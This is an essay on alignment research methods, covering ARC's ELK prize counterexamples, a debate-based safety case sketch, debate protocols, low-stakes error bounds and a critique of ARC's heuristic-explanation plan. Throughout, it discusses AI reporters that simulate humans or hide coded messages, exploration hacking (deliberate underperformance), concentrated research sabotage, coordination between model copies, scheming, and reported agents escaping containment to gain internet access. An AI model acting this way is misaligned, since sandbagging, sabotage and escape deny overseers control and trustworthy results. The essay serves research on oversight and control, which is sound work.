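In the comments under Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Shah's example was iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to break a difficult task into smaller ones that they can evaluate. Around 2016, people objected that this seemed unlikely to work for translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Christiano later told a more general failure story, which Shah thought was mostly a clearer statement of the same objection, so he asked what had changed to make Christiano start work on a different algorithm.

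Translation is a hard case because an AI learns it from a huge amount of text, and someone who speaks only English can't check even a small piece of the result. In the general version, what the AI learns along the way is too large for it to memorise and takes too much computation to work out again each time it is needed, so the learning can't be divided into pieces for assistants to do.

Christiano replied that his bar is low, and that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He thought someone could always have told a failure story about amplification, but over time he came to expect that the method would need bigger changes. When he first discussed the translation example, at a workshop he thought was in 2016, he hoped the learning itself could take place inside the amplification process. Until mid-2017, he thought it plausible that something like amplification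 would work without many big changes. By early 2018, he thought it needed fundamental new ingredients.

He gave several reasons for the delay. He had moved to more applied work in 2016, and there were "too many possibly-broken things" for each to get the attention it deserved. He also had to work through many examples before he had a clear idea of what an AI had to do to be safe in the worst case. Even in 2021, he didn't think it was obvious that amplification couldn't work, and he doubted that anyone had written up a clean argument against it.

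So a serious objection took about two years to change the mind of one of the people best placed to judge it. During that time, nobody had refuted amplification, but that was poor evidence that the method worked. An explicit conditional might have sped up the process. If amplification's supporters had written down the assumption that people can break any learned skill into pieces they can check, the translation example would have directly contradicted it.

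### Weighing counterexamples by probability

Abram Demski defended the builder–breaker method against Turner's complaint that it makes researchers chase speculative dangers. His version in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* doesn't assume the worst case. The builder may argue that a plan will probably work, but to dismiss a counterexample as too unlikely to matter, the builder must state the assumption that makes it unlikely.

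Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe, but with a billion coins the builder can ignore it. Demski adds that even an improbable counterexample can matter if the breaker could obviously produce many others like it. Together they may be too probable to dismiss, as with Shlegeris's hundred unlikely scenarios.

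The human simulator and Turner's AI that wants good feedback instead of diamonds belong to a large family of counterexamples. Demski thinks any robust plan has to confidently rule out the whole family. He also warns against reading such counterexamples as predictions. He argues only that rewards alone can't rule out AI systems seizing control of their own rewards, though someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are sure this will happen.

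In Demski's version, the breaker can attack an assumption or find a gap in the argument. If the assumptions hold and the plan still fails, the reduction is false. If an assumption is merely improbable, the reduction may be valid, but people have less reason to rely on it.

Researchers can sometimes protect themselves against a false assumption by having several arguments for the same conclusion. Demski imagines three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair, so that if any one assumption is false, one argument still has true premises. If each assumption is 90% likely and they are independent, a single argument has an 81% chance of having true premises, while the chance that at least one of the three does is 97%.

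Demski's version is better suited to deciding whether to rely on a reduction, because it depends on how likely the failures are. But unlike the odds for coins, the odds that training would produce a human simulator are unknown. ARC's version avoids this difficulty by letting any possible failure defeat a proposal, so a counterexample can succeed even if the failure it describes is unlikely.

### The ELK contest

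In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid members of the public to play the builder. The game got harder as it went on because, under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, new entries had to answer all the existing counterexamples as well as any ARC had since posted to earlier proposals.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that ARC thought a proposal overcame every counterexample listed so far, and ARC then described new counterexamples to the prize-winning ideas. It grouped about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. These are some of the main ones:

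| Proposal | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers and varies its answers arbitrarily | Honourable mention |
| Penalise a reporter if its workings help to predict what people will believe | The reporter is a human simulator with its workings scrambled | Honourable mention |
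| Reward a reporter if its answers help another AI | The reporter hides coded information in its answers | Prize, if the proposal dealt with simple codes |
| Penalise a reporter if small changes in the predictor's state change its answers a lot | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a small change that reverses a fact | Prize |
| Penalise a reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Fewer parts may be enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true | Prize |
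| Train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors | A predictor adds a new way of representing the world, and simulating people is simpler than translating it | Prize |

In the counterexample about using fewer parts of the predictor, a reporter can work out what people will believe from fewer parts than it needs to work out what is true, even though the first task sounds harder. Christiano and colleagues had already given an example in their report. A competent robber first tampers with the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it would have to look further to find out whether the robber takes it.

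Most of these counterexamples rely on the same pessimistic assumption, that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating what the predictor knows. Whenever the builder adds a test, the breaker adds a trick that lets the simulator pass it while staying simpler than a translator. The assumption may be false for real systems. If somebody showed that, many of the defeated proposals would be worth reconsidering.

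The contest amounted to far fewer than 197 independent attempts. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much they would converge. ARC listed names under six prize-winning ideas, and 16 of the 29 listings are under one of them, making the reporter useful to another AI. We can't tell from the contest whether there are only a few good ideas to find or whether people had similar ideas because they had all read the same report.

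ARC also refereed the contest, and it acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls", applying slightly different standards in the two halves, and doubtless making plenty of mistakes. One prizewinner wrote a rebuttal of the counterexample to their own proposal. ARC had warned entrants that the rules were not fully precise, which makes such disagreements hard to avoid.

ARC's contest is some evidence that ELK is hard to solve, at least in the worst case. It is much weaker evidence about how thoroughly people would search for flaws in a reduction, because ARC offered prizes for strategies to solve ELK. A contest to test a reduction claim would have to reward people for finding flaws in the claim.

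### What an unsuccessful search is worth

As evidence that an alignment method is safe, Christiano expects at best convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", not a proof. How strongly those years of failure would support the method's safety depends on how likely the searchers were to find a counterexample if there was one.

Suppose there is initially a chance p that a reduction has a counterexample, and a search would find it with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there is a counterexample falls to:

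p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a counterexample exists. If a search had a 90% chance of finding it, a failed search lowers the chance that one exists to 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, failure lowers that chance only to 44%.

A second failed search is weaker evidence against a counterexample if the searchers think alike. If the chance that a counterexample exists is 50%, and a group would have a 50% chance of finding it, then that group's failure lowers the chance that one exists to 33%. A second group's failure, with the same odds, lowers it to 20% if the two searches are independent, but leaves it at 33% if the second group would miss everything the first group missed. Researchers who learned the subject from the same few documents are probably closer to the second case.

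More time makes people likelier to find a counterexample only if they spend it on the right question. Amplification had been public for years, but the translation objection competed with many others for attention, and Christiano was partly occupied with applied work. The number of hours capable people have spent trying to break a claim is therefore a better measure of how well it has been tested than the claim's age.

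A proof can also go unchallenged because finding a gap in it brings no reward. Wei Dai, another reader of Christiano's essay, asked why flawed security proofs in cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test case. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proof. If they didn't, he thought it was probably because nobody cared much, since researchers couldn't publish a weakness without an actual attack.

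A breaker who has run out of ideas could also try to prove the reduction, because a step they can't prove is a good place to look for the next counterexample. A commenter on the essay quoted Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, who described how she and her colleagues would try to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, and then try to find an algorithm for it.

An organiser could partly measure d by giving the searchers a mixture of new claims and old ones with known flaws, and counting how many of the known flaws they find. The defeated strategies in the ELK report would be good material for searchers who haven't read it. A group's failure to break a new claim of similar difficulty would be fairly strong evidence for the claim if the group had found 18 of 20 known counterexamples, but weak evidence if it had found only four.

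All this applies only to claims precise enough to refute. The breaker could refute the first ELK strategy because Christiano and colleagues had specified the training data and what would count as a false answer. Nobody could refute a claim as vague as Armstrong's "almost sufficient". For such a claim, d is zero, so p doesn't change however many people search for a counterexample.

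## What does an alignment reduction look like when it is written out in full?

Anyone trying to refute a reduction needs a precise claim to test, and few claims about alignment are precise enough. One exception is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The paper sets out how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. It reduces that problem to training the agent by debate, plus several named assumptions.

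A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. Buhl and colleagues call their safety case a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Their diagrams show where each missing piece would go and leave some evidence boxes blank.

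In a forum version, UK AISI compresses the reduction into two steps. Debate solves outer alignment, given exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment and continued training during deployment then solve inner alignment well enough for low-stakes contexts. The full argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game. This requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward.
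2. An agent that plays this well makes few errors. This requires stability, meaning that small changes in the parts of an argument don't overturn its conclusion. It also requires good human input.
3. The error rate doesn't drift upwards during deployment. This requires developers to keep training the agent on its real work.
4. The deployment context can tolerate that error rate. This requires low stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions can do much damage.

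### The agent and its datacentre

The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question about AI research, such as how best to cache information in a program that operates a computer. It then uses the datacentre as it likes for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. In that time it does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

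A second copy of the system, the oracle, discusses ideas with developers but can't run code. Buhl and colleagues say it would need a similar argument of its own, covering dangers such as persuasion and blackmail. Their original problem is much narrower than alignment as a whole, because they exclude questions that involve value judgements, assume the system is not extremely superhuman, and count an agent as honest if its answers are correct.

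### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which means giving accurate training feedback to systems whose work humans cannot fully evaluate without help. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a company's software. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent then disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge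 only has to look up the version number, without having to understand the rest of the code.

A 2018 theorem shows how far this could go in principle. The formula (x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z) and (not-x or not-y or z) can be turned into a game. One player chooses true or false for x, her opponent chooses for y, and she then chooses for z. The question is whether she can make the formula true whatever her opponent does. She can, by making x false and z true. A game with 100 variables could go 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but if both players always make the best move, a judge can find the answer by checking the one game they played.

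Every problem in PSPACE reduces to a game of this kind. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. As *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) states the theorem, debate between unbounded debaters lets a polynomial-time judge decide problems in PSPACE. The paper also counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect and finds debate very efficient by this measure too.

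With cross-examination, the same judge can decide any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs. Nobody could read such a proof, so a debater might describe its parts inconsistently. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later stages of the debate and so can't adjust its answers to fit them.

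Both theorems assume players with unlimited computing power, who always find the best move. Any AI system we train will have limited power and could not do this for every problem in PSPACE. That limit can hurt an honest player more than a dishonest one, because a false argument can be much easier to construct than to refute.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Beth Barnes and Christiano reported this difficulty in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that the honest one knew it contained a mistake but couldn't find it. Such an argument is called obfuscated if finding the flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters.

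Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the problem with an example from Barnes about prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Bob, her opponent, knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. He picks an interval, and Alice divides it into ten again.

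If x has 600 digits, its smaller factor has about 300, so Bob has to guess right about 300 times in a row, and his chance of reaching the factor is roughly one in 10³⁰⁰. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and she doesn't need to.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument. A method from 2024 avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument at a level people can check. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works, so the debaters lose the advantage of discussing only the part in dispute.

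### Probabilities instead of refutations

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each combination of them is true. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim a judge can check. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is greater when the error is larger.

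Suppose Alice makes her ten claims about the factors of x. Bob replies that exactly one of them is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check that interval directly, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. Bob can therefore deny her conclusion without knowing where the factor is.

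But the same reply works against some honest arguments. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can still say that exactly one is false, which makes him completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 away from the truth on each subclaim. With 1,000 subclaims, he would be 0.001 away. Alice's reward for pointing this out may be too small to make up for what she lost by asserting a conclusion that Bob denied.

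This is why the protocol needs stability. Let s be a number such that, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance sε of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has s = 10. Suppose instead that six out of nine studies find that a drug works, and Alice argues that most do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion. If a random two are wrong, each of the six has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so s = 3. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to be off by at least a third on some study, and Alice can earn a substantial reward.

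If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This seems a reasonable trade for a question about drug trials, but it's a worse one for mathematics, where a proof fails if any step fails. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

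The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. The theorem was stated precisely enough for Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun to find the error and correct it, and they are now co-authors of the paper.

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob works out her argument's sensitivity, s, and she loses at once if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues from that subclaim. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1/s chance of picking a false subclaim. He doesn't need to know which ones are false, because a stable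 argument for a false conclusion must contain enough false subclaims to give a random choice that chance of finding one.

With s = 3 and three rounds, each debate has at least a one in 27 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 120 debates give a 99% chance of exposing it. If there were 99 studies instead of nine and two thirds of them supported the drug, s would be about 4, and the chance per debate would be about one in 64. Following every possible line of that debate would mean checking 99³, or nearly a million, final claims.

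This protocol improves on the earlier prover-estimator debate protocol in two ways. Its guarantee holds in the worst case for each question, not only on average over a distribution of questions. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other player does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way.

Li and colleagues also proved that if the debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by asking questions, the number of human judgments needed grows at least in proportion to sᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Buhl and colleagues had listed finding a protocol that doesn't need stability as an open problem, and the new theorem rules out such a protocol within this framework. Researchers might still avoid this limit by using Bob's own ability to solve the problems, or by finding structure in human judgment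 that a protocol could exploit.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its overall strategy. Buhl and colleagues divide this into three parts: that two players with realistic computing power could be in such an equilibrium, that training has stopped making progress, and that it hasn't stopped at a point worse than the equilibrium.

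The theorems give limited help with the first part. To prove that Bob has a good strategy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that corrects his probabilities whenever Alice can tell them apart from the truth. No developer could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a program for a good Bob exists and bounds its size, but training would still have to find that program.

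The bound is also very loose. Suppose a debate has nine subclaims in each of three rounds, s = 3, and we want the agent to answer at least 95% of questions correctly. The theorem requires that neither player can gain more than about 0.0001 by changing strategy, when payoffs run from −1 to 1. Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion on all but about one question in 8,100, and her arguments must be stable just as often. Ignoring constants, the formula allows Bob about 7 × 10¹⁷ calls to Alice's program for each bit in the question. He may need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Loose security proofs in cryptography have the same limitation.

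Buhl and colleagues think the most important way training can go wrong is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts, can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Suppose a debater could make a winning counterargument that would also teach people how to catch the debater lying. If it never uses that counterargument, it is never rewarded for it, and its scores may level off just as they would at a real equilibrium.

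An exploration guarantee would rule out exploration hacking. One idea is to fix Alice's strategy and train Bob further against her. If her score hardly drops, that is evidence she wasn't holding back. Another is to let a trusted model make many attempts and see whether it finds something better. Buhl and colleagues expect that a good solution will need new techniques for looking inside the model. They call their view that exploration hacking is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence blank.

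There is now some evidence that the danger is real. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained language models to underperform on certain tasks. Further reinforcement learning often failed to bring out the suppressed abilities, although the models still did well on other tasks. Monitoring the models or adding noise to their weights could detect the suppression, and training them on examples of good performance quickly restored their abilities. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training.

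Because Jang and colleagues built their models to behave this way, the experiments show that exploration hacking is possible but give little evidence of how often it would arise by itself. The countermeasures are encouraging, but detecting some exploration hacking is far from guaranteeing that there is none. A debater that does well while avoiding one inconvenient counterargument could be much harder to spot than a model that fails a whole class of tasks, and people may be unable to supply examples of good play in debates about superhuman research.

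### Does good play mean correct answers?

The second claim is that an agent at equilibrium is usually right. Nobody can check this directly, because people need debate for questions whose answers they can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary process, M, which explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every line of debate. M could not be run in practice. They argue that the agent gives roughly the answers that M would give, and that those answers are mostly true.

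Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first half of this argument, because M would find the flaw in them and the debaters might not. The second half again requires stability, because training only reaches an approximate equilibrium. The agent's answers therefore match those of a slightly disturbed version of M, and those answers must also be true. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that questions in AI research are stable enough, which leaves another gap in their argument.

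The conclusion could be false even if every final judgment is correct and the argument is stable. Suppose one subclaim uses "robust" to mean that a program tolerates random errors, and another uses it to mean that the program withstands attack. Both subclaims may be true, but a judge who sees only one of them can't notice the change in meaning. Buhl and colleagues raise this kind of case. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. So in addition to exploration guarantees, stability and good human input, the developer must show that breaking arguments into pieces is a reliable way to find the truth.

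Conversely, an experienced researcher may be right that an experiment isn't worth running but have no argument for that judgment that holds up under close examination. This would make debate less useful for planning research, which is a large part of the agent's job.

Good human input means that judges don't make too many systematic errors. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but if judges reliably prefer confident answers, the agent will learn to be confident. In the sketch, an AI system simulates the human judges, so the developer must show both that people judge well and that the simulation copies them faithfully. The AI system might even misrepresent human judgment on purpose. Trial debates about mathematics could show how often people judge correctly, though people might be worse at judging questions with no known answer. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be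 one of the hardest parts of the case.

Experiments on debate bear directly on this assumption. Buhl and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to 2024, report that debate made judges more accurate when debaters had information the judges lacked. Most of these experiments used questions about a text, and their protocols were simple and did little to break down arguments. Debate had not helped when debaters had little or no extra information. Li and colleagues' 2026 review still describes the results as "some evidence" that debate helps certain limited AI judges. It also mentions a large-scale method for training models in mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

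A judge who hasn't read a passage can check a quotation from it. The sketch depends on debate helping a judge who could read everything and still not understand it, so the success with hidden passages only weakly supports the second claim. The method for mathematics is closer to that case, but mathematics is also where answers are easiest to check.

### Does the error rate stay low?

An agent might behave well in training but differently in deployment, either because its new tasks are unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to behave well. Buhl and colleagues address both possibilities by continuing to train the agent during deployment. Two debaters argue about each of the agent's answers and actions, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results, so it faces the same pressure to be honest as it did before deployment.

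This avoids having to prove that the agent's good behaviour will generalize. But the earlier assumptions must still hold during deployment, because the debates must keep identifying errors and the agent must keep exploring. Retraining also happens only after a mistake, so the agent can make several bad decisions before anyone corrects it.

Low stakes are supposed to make that delay acceptable. Buhl and colleagues take the idea from Christiano's 2021 essay *Low-Stakes Alignment*. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between retrainings, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the agent's total shortfall compared with an aligned agent is O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant times ρk√T. Because the agent learns from its mistakes, its average loss per decision falls over time, so the total grows only with the square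 root of T.

Suppose the agent can lose at most a millionth of the value at stake in one decision, and the developer retrains it every 1,000 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 after 10,000 decisions, so the agent can lose at most a tenth of the value. After a million decisions the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out losing all of it.

The theorem doesn't help with these numbers. If each decision causes a loss of at most a millionth, then 10,000 decisions cause a loss of at most a hundredth, even without any retraining. The theorem's bound improves on this multiplication only when T exceeds k², which is a million here, and by that point the agent may have lost everything.

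If developers retrain ten times as often (k = 100), the bound after a million decisions is 0.1, whereas multiplication alone would allow the agent to lose everything. So whether a setting is "low stakes" depends on how quickly developers can respond as well as on how much harm one decision can do.

No real training objective is perfect, and debate allows some share of errors, ε′. Buhl and colleagues add a term for this, which makes the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The new term grows in proportion to T because further training doesn't remove mistakes that the objective fails to penalise. If ρ is one in a million and ε′ is 1%, this term is 0.01 after a million decisions and 1 after 100 million.

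### Can the setting tolerate the errors?

Buhl and colleagues consider three ways the agent could cause serious harm: sabotaging research, sending out malicious code, and escaping from the datacentre. They work through only the first. They argue that effective sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and Z is 50. The agent then averages ten errors per run, and if the errors were independent, 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But an agent that chooses when to fail, like the bank's dishonest fraud checker, could make 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others. The developer therefore needs a bound on the errors in each run, not just on the average.

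Some features of the plan make such concentrated sabotage harder. Another version of the model acts as a checker and debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Resetting the datacentre stops the agent from leaving notes for its next run. But Buhl and colleagues point out that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, and that a series of papers could mislead people without containing any false statements. They have no complete answer to either problem.

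The assumption that every error does as much harm as it can is easier to justify, and it removes the need to find out what the agent wants. But it also makes the value of Z crucial, and nobody has measured Z. Z could also fall during deployment, since training that makes the agent more capable may enable it to do more harm with fewer actions.

The other two threats depend on containment, and recent evidence about it is discouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model briefly exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with no internet access. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood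 Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

These incidents show that a developer can't establish that a sealed datacentre is low-stakes just by describing the intended setup. If the agent can get out, a few decisions might cause enormous harm, and ρ is no longer small. The incidents don't refute the claim that the datacentre in the sketch is low-stakes, because OpenAI's setup was not sealed in that way.

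### Safety cases for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes using safety cases at an earlier stage. It argues that companies should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

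The sketch has the opposite gap, because no bound on the agent's errors applies until the agent reaches equilibrium. A developer following Buhl and colleagues would therefore need a separate argument that the agent is safe during debate training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. It said that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. A safety case based on those measures mainly argues that a model couldn't do serious damage, whereas Buhl and colleagues are trying to argue that a model won't do damage even if it can.

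### How strong is the argument?

Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques", so no developer could use it today to show that an agent is safe. But they provide most of what an explicit conditional should include: the procedure, the error rates, the setting and many of the ways the argument could fail. Readers can therefore tell which parts have become more credible since 2025.

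The theory of debate has advanced despite the error in its first theorem. It now has a simpler protocol with a worst-case guarantee for each question, and a proof that the dependence on stability is unavoidable within the framework. There has been much less progress on the other assumptions. Experiments have made exploration hacking a more concrete worry but have not produced a guarantee against it, and developers have learned that containment is harder than they thought. It is still unknown whether the questions that matter in AI research have stable arguments.

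The core and remaining problems may not all be easier than the original one. Exploration guarantees are probably easier than detecting whether a model is scheming. A developer would have to show that the model isn't passing up reward, which is a measurable quantity, and wouldn't need a definition of scheming. It is less clear that getting good human input is easier. If people's systematic errors are largest on the questions where they most need help, then assuming good input leaves much of the difficulty that debate was meant to remove.

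A successful case would also be limited to one agent in a sealed datacentre, answering questions without value judgements. Buhl and colleagues accept that their low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In Carlsmith's terms, this would be handling alignment for a particular task, not solving it. Buhl and colleagues hope that such an agent could help with the research needed for high-stakes systems. Their sketch is therefore a possible first step in the plan to automate alignment research, though the later steps would need their own reductions.

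## What happened when ARC's chain of reductions was examined?

The debate sketch contains one reduction, but the plan ARC pursued after its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) contained several, with the core problem of each serving as the original problem of the next. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published three critical essays about the plan after he left. By his account, people at ARC usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, and he would have given it much less. ARC researchers answered some of his objections and accepted others, and the plan has since changed a good deal.

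### The chain in 2024

ARC first reduced most of alignment to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and robustness. ELK matters because overseers can't penalise what they can't see. Robustness means an AI keeps behaving well in situations unlike its training. The main threat to it is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only because doing so helps it gain power later. The reduction left out the question of what the AI should pursue, which someone would still have to decide.

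ARC then reduced ELK and robustness to two more technical problems. One is mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging an output that a model produced by an unusual mechanism. In a carefully chosen set of examples from the SmartVault, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the video looks the same but has a different cause, and the detector should raise an alarm. It should do the same if an AI that behaved well in training suddenly turns on its overseers.

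The other is low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of failures too rare to find by running the model. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses and developers test it 10,000 times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A model that fails once in a trillion uses would probably also show none. But over a billion uses, the first would fail about 10,000 times, while the second probably never would. If developers could estimate the failure rate without waiting for failures, they could train the model to reduce it.

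Finally, ARC reduced both of these problems to finding heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of why a model behaves as it does that fall short of proof. Mathematicians already use similar informal arguments. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. But near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers, and this chance would fall too slowly as the numbers grew for the pairs to run out. People can improve the argument by pointing out something it ignores. If n is an odd prime, then n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but it is also more likely to be divisible by 3, which lowers that chance by a quarter.

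ARC conjectured that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation like this, not much longer than a statement of the fact, and called this the no-coincidence principle. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the principle should apply to facts about its behaviour too. ARC hoped to build an algorithm that would find the explanation while the network trained. The explanation might be as long as the network, and no human would be able to read it. Other algorithms would use it to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, or compare it with what the network did on a new input to detect anomalies.

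Matolcsi found the principle dubious even for mathematics, and thought that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement. By the time he wrote, ARC had put that project aside to work on whatever mattered most for neural networks.

### Facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi's greatest worry was that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes an election and its causes, none of which are in the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to accept as a bare fact, or empirical regularity, that one word usually follows the other. But an explanation should not accept as a bare fact that a model behaves nicely whenever asked to, because a scheming model would also do that in tests.

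At the time, ARC wanted to score explanations in a way that would lead the search to use its limited computing power on the most important facts first, rather than to draw a line between the two. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned how the two facts are connected. An explanation that derived both from gravity would ordinarily be better. But a search rewarded for finding it might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model itself hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people.

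Explanations that mention goals cause a similar difficulty. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if we don't know how they do it. "A competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" is the same kind of explanation, and it is true of both an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the video.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, a defender of the plan pointed out that ordinary training already determines what a network spends capacity on. A network learns to memorise "Barack Obama" but to work out from a general rule that pears fall, without being told to do either. The defender suggested that the search for explanations might imitate whatever training does. Matolcsi replied that training favours simple models that predict well, and that scheming models can be among them. The search would have to explain scheming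 reliably, even where this didn't affect the model's performance. This seems right, and the defender's analogy doesn't supply the missing score.

Jacob Hilton of ARC at first defended a more modest goal. He thought the best case for the research was that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would very likely be useful for something if it were developed far enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He saw anomaly detection and low probability estimation as test cases that ARC might revise. Matolcsi answered that even this goal requires dealing with empirical regularities. After more thought and discussion with others, Hilton agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data.

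The one exception Hilton could think of was estimating the chance of a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs. Another neural network could generate those inputs, which would make the problem fully formal. But someone would then have to explain the second network, which also learned from real data. Hilton still preferred to work out what a heuristic explanation is before dealing with empirical regularities, though he now thought ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

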